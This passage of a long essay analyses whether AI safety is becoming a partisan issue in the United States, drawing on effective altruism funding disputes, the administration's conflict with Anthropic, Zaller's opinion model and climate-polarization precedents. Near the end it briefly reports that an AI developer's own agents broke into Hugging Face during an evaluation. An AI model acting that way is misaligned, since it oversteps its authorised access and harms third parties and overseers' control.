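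Weiss-Blatt has also collected evidence for a simpler explanation, that alarming stories about AI attract readers, which gives editors a reason to publish them even without a grant. In February 2023 The New York Times published Kevin Roose's disturbing conversation with a Microsoft chatbot, and according to a Microsoft executive it became one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. A journalist at The Guardian said that its article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best cases.

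None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. As Adelstein says, some wealthy people agreeing with a claim isn't an argument against it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, decades before Open Philanthropy existed. A reasonable reader might still count fifty reports from groups with one funder as far fewer than fifty independent opinions, but would then have to look at the arguments themselves.

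### "Safety" and "woke AI"

Many conservatives disliked AI safety before they had heard of effective altruism, because they thought it meant censorship. The mistake is easy to make because social media companies have "trust and safety" teams that remove posts. AI companies also use the word "safety", and often the same training methods, for teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for both bioweapon recipes and offensive jokes. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and conservatives took this as proof that left-wing engineers were tampering with the truth.

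In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI". According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), the administration promised to require federal contractors' models to match its own views on subjects such as climate change, transgender identity and diversity programmes. Officials said they were demanding truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". On either description, the dispute was about what chatbots tell people and had little to do with whether a model can escape its developers' control or help someone make a pathogen. A person could easily oppose political filters and still want very strict tests for those dangers.

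Advocates could hope to clear up that confusion by explaining what they meant. But by September 2026 such explanations were not much use, because Trump and his officials were directly attacking the warnings of catastrophe.

### The administration against Anthropic

The conflict with Anthropic escalated in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks, then still czar, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". His post about the Doomer Industrial Complex followed in November. Anthropic's position, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, is that every AI company, including Anthropic, needs more scrutiny.

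In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, one on the mass surveillance of Americans and the other on weapons that operate without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that if it didn't drop them by a Friday in late February, it would lose a $200 million contract and he would designate it a supply-chain risk. That Friday, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

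The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* presents this as an attempt by effective altruists to impose their moral calculations on an elected government. It also repeats the older complaint that the same people use "AI safety" as a reason to censor questions about social issues. It makes the sharp point that Anthropic had just loosened its own safety policy because of commercial competition, so the company seemed more willing to bend its principles for business than for the military. But people can support both restrictions without being effective altruists. Plenty of conservatives oppose mass surveillance, and Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's AI is too unreliable to control them.

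### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 170 million views by the time DataRepublican, a pseudonymous critic of effective altruism, published *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*. DataRepublican recalls that prominent Democrats and AI executives quickly shared the post and that right-wing influencers suspected a campaign. The influencers began tracing the money behind nonprofits such as METR, which tests advanced AI models, and kept finding the words "effective altruism". Within days of the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed.

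On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, "The whole thing is a hoax." He wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In another post, he said that the people predicting disaster from AI were the same ones who had predicted it from climate change, and that the public would soon learn these people were working for others who didn't have America's interests at heart.

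In the same few days, a Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* treats this as the start of the conflict, although influencers had already been tracing the funding.

The slogan came from the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and not from Defense Secretary Hegseth's account. The difference matters because Hegseth's own words would carry more weight than a social media manager's. Most reports credit the department as a whole, or its "official accounts", but the post that Scribner cites came from @DoWCTO. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) shows a screenshot from the same account. The letters stand for the chief technology officer of the Department of War, Trump's name for the Defense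 Department, and Michael holds that job. He has also criticized AI safety himself, so the slogan wasn't just a junior employee's stray joke. He told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and his office's account posted the clip.

Sacks was no longer czar when he repeated his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex." By 19 April, the Philadelphia Inquirer was calling him the former czar, and he had started his own AI super PAC. In September, Scribner described him as an adviser to Trump. Some people in the argument kept using his old title, which made his words sound more official than they were.

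On 24 September Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, revealed that a memo against effective altruism had begun circulating in the White House that week. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House, so "the White House memo" is a slightly misleading name. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, gives the memo's title, which translates roughly as "Effective Altruism: Opposition Research File". Campaigns compile such files to embarrass their opponents.

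The memo's author accuses effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". A passage on "the Anthropic knot" links the movement to Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president) and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The author also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but doesn't tie them directly to Amodei.

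The family and funding ties are real, but Amodei has repeatedly said that he doesn't belong to the effective altruism movement, and his sister told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term. Readers who know how many early employees and investors came from the movement may find these denials a little too convenient. Some effective altruists do work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, but the phrase "over families" is unfair, because the movement's principles don't specify how much people should keep for their families. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* states the underlying objection more directly: effective altruists put calculated utility above ordinary duties to family, God and country.

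People outside Trump's camp were hostile too. A Democratic donor invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The New Republic criticises the movement from the left for giving the very rich a moral excuse to accumulate wealth and power.

The administration's own position was inconsistent. Five days after the memo became public, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, the company at the centre of the supposed plot, and its rivals Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it may have been little more than good publicity before the midterms. Still, Trump had no obvious reason to back an external auditor if he thought the whole danger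 was a hoax.

### The replies

Project Syndicate published the English version of Singer's essay on 13 October. He wrote that he had at first taken the slogan for satire, and he wondered how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. The memo had called him the movement's philosophical point of reference, which he thought exaggerated his importance. He objected that it brought up his most controversial opinions without showing that they had influenced anyone in the movement. He also denied being an "AI doomer" and said he had often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. But he no longer regards control of AI as a problem for the distant future, and he accused Trump of turning it, like climate change, into a partisan weapon.

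A week later Singer's newsletter carried a second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), posted by Suzi Jamil. Both replies credit the charity evaluator GiveWell and its donors with more than 340,000 lives saved, or expected to be saved, but one puts the money at over $2.6 billion and the other at $1.4 billion. The second reply is much more political. It mocks Trump's approval rating, condemns his cuts to foreign aid and his tax cuts for the rich, and gives the administration advice for the midterms. Many effective altruists would agree with all of this, but a Republican who suspected that the movement was part of the opposition would probably feel more certain after reading it. Neither reply discusses who funds AI safety groups.

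The Centre for Effective Altruism responded more mildly. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told the news agency AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. The interview ran on 9 November in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), after the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult". Robinson welcomed the attention because it had made people curious. He said it was false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that for many years global health and development had received much more of the movement's money. This answers the claim that effective altruists care only about AI, but not Weiss-Blatt's argument, because a movement can spend most of its money on global health and still fund most of the groups that warn about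 AI.

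## The view that party competition decides, whatever the movement says

Robinson hopes that a better explanation of effective altruism would win it a fairer hearing. If party competition decides whether AI safety becomes partisan, his explanation will make little difference to AI policy. AI may take people's jobs, raise their electricity bills and make a few companies extraordinarily rich, and Democrats and Republicans already fight about work, energy and money. Once enough voters care about AI, politicians will fit it into those fights to win votes.

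Around the start of Trump's second term, an EA Forum contributor argued that the people promoting AI had chosen the right, so the opposition would settle on the left, where many already distrust big business and want more regulation. The contributor thought effective altruists contradicted themselves by expecting AI to transform nearly everything while also expecting the right words to keep it out of party politics. The contributor warned that if they didn't accept the partisan split, some other left-wing movement against AI would leave them behind.

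Others on the forum were less sure that each side's position was fixed. One pointed to the quarrel among Trump's supporters over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners, as a sign that technology executives don't control the right. This person thought the left would probably oppose AI anyway, so effective altruists should encourage opposition on the right. Another expected unions to lead the resistance to AI once unemployment rose, and noted that they can lean left or right.

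The commenter who cited the FRONTIER Act against Ngo expects AI safety to be partisan by 2028 if AI keeps improving, regardless of what effective altruists and rationalists did. The commenter argues that more capable AI will get more attention, and that American institutions make prominent issues partisan. There are only two serious parties, they don't form coalition governments, and candidates must first please their own side's primary voters.

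The date is a guess, and salience can't be the whole explanation. Nearly everyone cares about cancer, but the parties don't divide over whether to cure it. They divide when some of their voters or donors want different things. This applies to AI if one side wants it built quickly and the other wants it slowed down.

### How voters follow politicians

The standard account of how voters come to share their leaders' opinions is the receive-accept-sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller published in 1992. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a university course handout, sets it out as four axioms.

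The more attention people pay to an issue, the more messages about it they receive and understand. They then accept or resist those messages. They tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. A Republican who doesn't know that a proposal comes from Democrats has no partisan reason to reject it. Each accepted message becomes a consideration, which is a reason for leaning one way or the other, and recent considerations come to mind most easily. People may have no settled opinion before a pollster calls. They answer by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare.

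An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether politicians agree. Suppose the leaders of both parties put out ten messages in favour of safety tests for AI. Attentive voters receive eight of them, inattentive voters receive two, and everyone accepts 90% of what they receive. Everyone starts with one consideration against the tests. Attentive voters end up with 7.2 considerations in favour and one against, so a consideration picked at random favours the tests 7.2/8.2 = 88% of the time. For inattentive voters, the figure is 1.8/2.8 = 64%. Attentive voters therefore support the tests more than inattentive voters do, whichever party they belong to.

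Now suppose that Democratic leaders send five messages for the tests and Republican leaders send five against. For simplicity, this example leaves out the starting consideration. An attentive Republican receives four messages from each side and accepts 90% of the Republican ones but, knowing where the others come from, only 20% of the Democratic ones. That makes 3.6 considerations against the tests and 0.8 in favour, or 18% support. The same rates in reverse give 82% support for an attentive Democrat, so the partisan gap is 64 points. Inattentive voters receive one message from each side and often miss the party label, so they might accept 60% of the other side's messages and still accept 90% of their own side's. Support is 60% among inattentive Democrats and 40% among inattentive Republicans, a gap of only 20 points.

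Both patterns occur in real politics. Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* begins with President Nixon's surprise decision in 1971 to control wages and prices, which commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised even though it departed sharply from his administration's policy. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) illustrates the opposite pattern with a 2008 survey of registered voters on taxes, Iraq, abortion, handguns, climate and several other issues. Well-informed Democrats and Republicans held their own side's positions most consistently. Among the best-informed quarter, 89% of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not support government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to leave. A view on the Iraq war doesn't imply a view on carbon dioxide, so many of these people had probably taken both opinions from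 their party. But Zaller concedes that a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that they had reasoned their way to them.

Zaller also came to doubt how much such opinions matter. Gabriel Lenz had found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight in elections. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," Zaller wrote. Leaders also can't easily change some opinions, such as the fear of communism or the hatred of taxes. In 1963 President Kennedy acted on the belief that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to the communists, though polls showed no such depth of feeling. Fear of AI could be an opinion of this kind, in which case many of Trump's voters will go on worrying even if he calls the danger a hoax.

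Zaller later concluded that new partisan policies come mainly from interest groups, intellectuals and activists who care intensely about one subject and work to nominate candidates who will act on it. He admits that his evidence isn't strong. If he is right, small groups like these can matter, and a few hundred committed people with money could form one, whether they work for AI safety donors or for AI companies.

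For AI, the original model predicts a small partisan gap as long as leading politicians agree or say little. If they split, the gap should open first, and most widely, among voters who follow politics closely. Less attentive voters should move later or hardly at all. If the leaders then switch sides, their attentive supporters should switch too. A poll that reports only party averages could easily miss the start of the gap. Effective altruists' essays would affect the result only if politicians or commentators repeated or attacked their arguments in front of voters.

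### Climate change as the precedent

People who worry about AI safety becoming partisan often compare it with climate change, on which American voters of both parties once held nearly the same views. The table uses two questions that Gallup has asked for many years. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, and those for 2001 and 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

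| Opinion | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Warming is due more to human activity than to nature | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2008 | 73% | 42% | 31 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Grist's *Poll* reports that the gap on the first question was already 13 points in 2001. About two-thirds of the widening took place between 1997 and 2008, when Democrats rose by thirty points and Republicans fell by only six, so it was not all due to Republicans turning against science. Most of the Republican decline on that question came later. The wording of the question also matters. When Muhlenberg College (2025) asked whether there is solid evidence that temperatures are rising, 52% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats agreed.

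Politicians divided over the environment before the public did. Dunlap recalls that Nixon signed major environmental laws passed by a Democratic Congress. The parties' voting records on the environment diverged noticeably after Republicans won the House in 1994. Among the public, Democrats' support for more environmental spending was typically only about ten points above Republicans' until the mid-1990s, and the gap began to widen late in the decade. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party increasingly influenced how much Americans worried about the environment.

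There is also good evidence that attentive voters divided most. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) used ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that more educated Democrats were more concerned about warming, while education had a weaker or even opposite effect among Republicans. If the parties had divided simply because people didn't know the science, education should have brought them together.

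Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Those doubts presumably come from somewhere other than politicians, such as church. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Tesler also reports a survey experiment suggesting that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming, as the model would predict.

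But researchers disagree about which leaders did the damage, and many blame industry. *The Guardian* and others have documented how fossil-fuel companies paid to spread doubt about climate change. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of this research, names Chevron, ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Peabody among the companies that worked through trade associations and front groups. It also cites a count of 141 books promoting environmental scepticism published between 1972 and 2005, 130 of them linked to conservative think tanks. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* adds that donors such as the Koch brothers gave at least $48 million to groups that deny global warming.

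Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more emphasis on who delivers the message. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, quarter by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and year by year from 1986. Changes in climate scepticism, including among Republicans, tracked cues from party politicians, especially Democrats. They think Republicans heard Democrats calling for action and reacted against it. Because the two trends could have moved together for other reasons, they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online, which they say strengthens the case that the cues caused the changes.

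In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula wrote that there was little evidence that the industry's campaign had reached the public directly in any meaningful way. George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, replied that oil companies and libertarian think tanks had supplied the arguments that filled a vacuum. He thought a confident performer with a good story would always beat a nervous scientist full of caveats. Both sides may be right, because a think tank can persuade a senator or radio host whom voters then copy. Dunlap thinks something like this happened. He credits the campaign against Al Gore and conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the evidence around the time of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on emissions.

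If Merkley and Stecula are right, Ngo has a point about AI, because advocates who let Democrats become the face of AI safety would give Republicans a reason to reject it. But the messenger who mattered for climate was Al Gore, a former vice president and presidential candidate. Climate activists could have chosen other allies, but they had limited control over whether he spoke.

### Where the comparison fails

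The climate comparison fits AI in that most voters can't check the technical claims about either subject themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how people fall back on elite cues in such cases. If anything, voters may rely on those cues more with AI, since climate scientists broadly agree about human-caused warming, while AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophe.

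The heads of several leading AI companies, however, have publicly warned about the harm their products could cause, whereas oil companies spent years encouraging doubt about the harm from theirs. A Republican who rejects the AI warnings must therefore disagree with executives as well as activists. Critics can accuse those executives of seeking regulatory capture, a charge that would have made little sense against an oil company denying climate change.

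The AI industry also differs from the fossil fuel industry in where it is based and whom it employs. Coal and oil support many workers in Republican states, who have reason to fear climate policy. The leading AI companies are mostly in California, and one forum contributor with experience of organising technology workers noted that Bernie Sanders received far more donations from employees of big technology companies in 2020 than any other candidate. These employees may not follow if their employers move to the right. The harms also differ in timing. Climate policy imposes costs now to prevent gradual harm, whereas many voters could lose their jobs to AI within a few years, whichever party they support. Those voters could weigh their own experience against what their party tells them.

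### Britain

AI safety policy in Britain began under the Conservatives. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour kept the testing institute that Rishi Sunak's government had set up. In February 2025, Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security and away from bias and free speech. Labour had also promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it delayed the legislation.

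This shows that a change of government need not bring a reversal, even when power passes from right to left. It also counts against the idea that AI safety is inherently left-wing. British parties compete hard for votes, as American ones do, so competition alone doesn't make parties take opposing positions on AI.

Still, this was an easy test. Few British voters were choosing a party because of AI, and an institute that tests models by agreement places little burden on the companies. Britain's climate policy suggests how long such a consensus can last. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs against, and for years governments of both parties accepted it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Her party was losing voters to Reform UK, which opposed the country's climate targets. Tesler had found that only in the United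 States did following politics make conservatives more sceptical about climate change and liberals less so, so the British parties had started from a much better position than the American ones.

### Whether one party is enough

Some effective altruists think partisanship would be tolerable. One forum contributor pointed out that much major legislation has come from a single party. A committed party can pass laws when it has a majority. When it doesn't, its officials can still take small steps, and its donors and campaigners keep working, as they do on abortion and the environment. A proposal that nobody dislikes is easier to ignore. All else equal, the contributor would still prefer neutrality, but not enough to keep quiet when a candidate offers support.

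Climate policy shows what a committed party can do. In 2009 a bill to limit emissions passed the House with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without one Republican vote in either chamber. It offered tax credits for electric cars, wind and solar power, and home improvements, among other things.

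In July 2025, Republicans passed a budget law that removed many of the credits, with no Democratic votes. The credit for new electric cars, worth up to $7,500, ended that September, and credits for home improvements ended in December. To qualify, wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or begin operating by the end of 2027. Much of the investment had gone to Republican districts, and 21 House Republicans had asked their leaders in March to protect the energy credits, but nearly all of them voted for the law. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and geothermal energy mostly survived, perhaps because Republicans prefer those technologies.

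Wider research is consistent with this view. In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were in more danger when the balance of parties in Congress differed from the balance when the programmes began, so any law faces a risk when power changes hands. The finding doesn't directly show that votes from both parties protect a law, though a party has less reason to repeal a law its own members helped pass.

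But one-party laws don't always fall. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 with no Republican votes, and in 2017 a Senate attempt to repeal parts of it failed by one vote. By then millions of people had health insurance because of the law and would have noticed its loss. An AI safety law would be harder to defend, because nobody could point to a catastrophe it had prevented. It would impose costs on identifiable companies, and the people it protected might not know it existed. In that respect it would be closer to Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, although Congress repeals laws much more slowly.

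A forum post on preventing politicisation describes an outcome worse than repeal, in which one party opposes AI safety altogether, and uses guns as an example. After hardliners took over the National Rifle Association at its 1977 convention, it changed its focus from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms, and gun policy became a matter of party identity. Some states then let people carry guns without a permit, while others expanded background checks. Many people in both parties still support keeping guns from those under domestic-violence restraining orders. The author expects some AI safety measures to keep similar support, and thinks the harm from partisanship depends on how many measures are needed.

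Whether a strict law is better than a lasting one also depends on how soon it is needed. If the most dangerous systems arrive within three years, a strict law that lasts three years could be worth more than a weak one that lasts thirty. Someone who expects the danger to build up over decades should care much more about what happens after the next election, and should probably settle for a weaker law that both parties will accept.

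### Laws that pass while nobody is looking

The commenter who expects partisanship by 2028 would rather delay it, and borrows two strategies from Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. Advocates could keep AI's salience low for a while, or offer compromises and use the threat of populist anger to get them accepted. The first strategy relies on what Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias named "Secret Congress" in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021.

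They argue that Congress often passes bills with votes from both parties because the public isn't paying attention. Passing a famous bill, unlike an obscure one, looks like a victory for the president, so members of the other party have a reason to stop it. They may also fear a primary challenger who accuses them of helping the enemy. Slow Boring cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that presidents tend to increase partisan disagreement in Congress on the issues they champion.

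Congress often passes major laws with votes from both parties. In Obama's last two years, large majorities of both parties rewrote federal school policy and spent $305 billion on transport. Under Trump in 2020, Congress put $35 billion into clean-energy research and cut the use of a powerful group of greenhouse gases, and hardly anyone called it a climate bill. In 2021, 68 senators voted to spend $250 billion on science and semiconductors, after the bill's supporters added language about competing with China. Members also attach many smaller bills to the spending packages that Congress has to pass, and both parties usually take part.

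Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* objects that bipartisan support may cause obscurity, rather than result from it. Journalists don't write much about bills that everyone supports, so bipartisan bills would be obscure even if obscurity did nothing to help them. The review's best counterexample is the 2021 infrastructure law, which 19 Republican senators voted for even though Biden championed it and it was in the news for months. Lee's research still gives advocates a good reason not to ask a president to lead on their issue, especially if they need votes from the other party.

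For AI safety, this approach requires patient work with congressional staff and few public warnings. That would suit the people who already brief both parties, but not those who think the public needs to hear that it is in danger. After Coxon's resignation post and Trump's own posts in September 2026, the issue was also becoming harder to keep quiet. Congress could still quietly add money for testing or protection for whistleblowers to a larger bill. It could hardly do the same with a licensing requirement for every developer of powerful AI, because the companies would publicize it.

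## The view that the divide runs inside each party

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief White House strategist, and Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, both want the government to restrain the AI companies. On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, they spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom, as NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported. Party competition alone doesn't explain their agreement very well. Some people think the real divide puts populists, religious conservatives and much of the left against accelerationists and their allies in both parties.

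In *AI as Political Issue*, a religious blogger at Patheos writes that AI could unite grassroots conservatives and liberals against the business wings of both parties. Working-class Trump voters fear for their jobs, and the teachers, lawyers and programmers who vote Democratic may have even more to fear. But politicians in both parties want donations from the billionaires who are building AI.

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides the right into three camps. Sceptics, who tend to be religious or populist, want constraints on AI. Techno-optimists want companies to build it as fast as possible. The overwhelming majority of elected Republicans belong to a pro-business middle, which usually sides with the optimists but will make small concessions. For example, they might ask data centres to pay more for electricity but oppose limits on where companies build them.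 The two more committed camps are therefore competing for a majority that, according to the magazine, hasn't thought much about AI.

### Religious conservatives

Religious conservatives fear that AI will damage families, education and children's minds, and they dislike seeing machines treated like humans. Many sceptics on the right welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's formal letter warning about AI. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future, told The American Conservative that AI was already harming children, workers and communities, and that even its builders couldn't say where it was going. The sceptics usually propose fairly modest measures, such as limiting minors' access to chatbots.

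Some social conservatives want their movement to do more about AI. After abortion opponents lost badly in ballot measures, Camosy (2026) urged them in *It's Time for Pro-Lifers to Engage the AI Revolution* to take up AI as well. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) complains that big technology companies are directing Trump's second-term coalition and have misled social conservatives.

Religious critics of effective altruism object mainly to how it values a life. The Dossier cites Peter Singer's view that newborn babies don't have the same claim to life as self-aware people. Anyone who opposes abortion because they believe all human lives have equal dignity will find this appalling. DataRepublican adds that effective altruists ignore species as well as borders in their calculations, and cites Rethink Priorities estimates in which 32 shrimp have the same moral weight as one human. DataRepublican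 acknowledges that the think tank doesn't offer these as absolute measures of worth, but still concludes that effective altruists don't necessarily see themselves as humanity's advocates. This conclusion is odd, because effective altruists are best known for worrying about human extinction.

Believers have a real disagreement with Singer, but it gives them no reason to oppose rules on AI. Singer also says his critics haven't shown that his most controversial opinions influenced effective altruism. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan now recruit Republicans, parents and faith leaders to prevent an AI catastrophe. Brendan told Shapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, that MAGA voters support safeguards and that Americans don't trust the technology companies.

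### National conservatives and populists

National conservatives want the state to defend the nation, the family and religious tradition. At their conference in September 2025, nearly all the speakers were deeply suspicious of the technology industry. Some thought AI could be useful if people controlled it properly, while others expected "civilizational suicide". Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the argument that America must develop AI quickly to beat China. He said that accepting it meant giving up everything else, including "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". More surprisingly for a conference on the right, he also wanted conservatives to learn from trade unions, which have long experience with new technology.

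Shyam Sankar of Palantir defended the industry at the conference, comparing technology founders to the Founding Fathers, but few people seemed to agree. In his closing remarks, Bannon said AI might have tremendous benefits but nobody understood the downside. He doubted that the people building it were loyal to the United States, and the crowd applauded. People who attend such a conference are hardly typical Republicans, but they include the activists and writers who might give populist politicians their ideas.

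A year later Bannon had a rough programme. In an interview for NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he called for immediate executive action while Congress worked on laws, and perhaps a regulator like the Atomic Energy Commission. He would cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese citizens from American AI companies, which he thinks would give Washington time to write rules without halting American AI development. The expulsions could deprive those companies of top researchers. Of 100 top Chinese AI researchers working at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later.

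In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (2026), Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, calls AI a test of the moral covenant that binds the nation, but his main remedy is ordinary product liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he said that companies should pay when their agents (AI systems that act on their own) crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, his planned bill would also cover users who deploy agents recklessly, and would let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. He told the hearing he didn't know whether the warnings about extinction were accurate. He would probably decline to choose between the AI executives and their critics on that question.

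Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed a Citizen Bill of Rights for Artificial Intelligence. The American Conservative classes him as a sceptic, like Hawley, though it considers him more of an establishment Republican.

These politicians mostly attack the companies. The best source for a national conservative attack on effective altruism itself is "Misanthropic Altruism", an essay in Compact magazine by William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. Thibeau starts from a parent's love for a daughter, which he thinks effective altruists regard as an evolutionary defect. He argues that educated people learned after the Second World War to see nation, religion and family as sources of fascism, and that once they had lost these loyalties, they were ready for a creed that treats everyone alike.

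Thibeau then borrows an idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought the typical figure of the twentieth century was the bureaucrat, whose authority rests on apparently neutral facts. Thibeau says effective altruists convert every good into units such as lives saved or dollars per outcome, which hides the moral choices involved. He thinks adding perhaps 10^58 future beings to the calculation makes any existing country look unimportant, and that the result would be to dissolve America in the name of humanity.

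Thibeau is right that choosing what to count is a moral decision. But he describes the movement as more demanding than its official principles, which apply only to what people set aside for altruism. He also brings in the Zizians, a violent group that broke away from the Bay Area rationalists, though their crimes are little evidence about people who donate bed nets.

Thibeau's essay shows that someone can dislike effective altruism and still want strict rules for AI companies. He wants Congress to make the donors behind important AI companies disclose their grants. He also wants companies that sell AI to the government to reveal the instructions and values they train into their models and submit to audits. Many AI safety advocates would welcome that. They would be less happy with his demands that models carry out lawful orders without an engineer's veto and that the government favour open-weight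 models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall if they prove dangerous after thousands of people have copies.

### The technology right and libertarians

The technology right is more afraid of delay. Its best-known members include David Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The American Conservative calls it the smallest of the three camps but says it has enormous influence because of its money, its energy and its friends at the top of government. Its members expect AI to cure terrible diseases and greatly increase economic growth, and they fear that China will get there first. They want federal preemption of state laws, heavy investment in data centres and power, and as few rules as possible. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works at OpenAI, excitedly described AI as a train that can lay its own tracks, while Littlejohn compared it to a runaway train.

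Sacks and Sankar accuse effective altruists of exaggerating the danger in order to control everyone else. But in September 2026, Sacks made an argument much like Hawley's. When AI executives called for a slowdown, he told them to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). He said their real worry was product liability for a damaging cyberattack. Hawley also rejects an antitrust exemption, and Bannon accused the companies of building "a moat, a cartel". But Sacks thinks liability makes a regulator's approval unnecessary, while Hawley wants stricter liability and Bannon wants a regulator.

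Libertarians have a more general objection to government power. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by another Republican, John Kennedy, requiring AI companies to have a way to shut down a rogue system. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) reports that Paul said it would be crazy to regulate an entire industry in one day. The article agrees with him, complaining that the bill sounded like the government telling a company how to make its products.

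RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) makes a related argument against Hawley's liability plan, comparing it to making a car company pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison works when a criminal uses an AI model as a tool, but it is much less convincing for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, because OpenAI's own agents broke in during an evaluation.

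Paul's objection had nothing to do with effective altruism. Libertarians may be more comfortable with the movement than conservatives. In the 2024 EA Survey, libertarians outnumbered respondents on the right and centre-right combined.

### Democrats close to the industry

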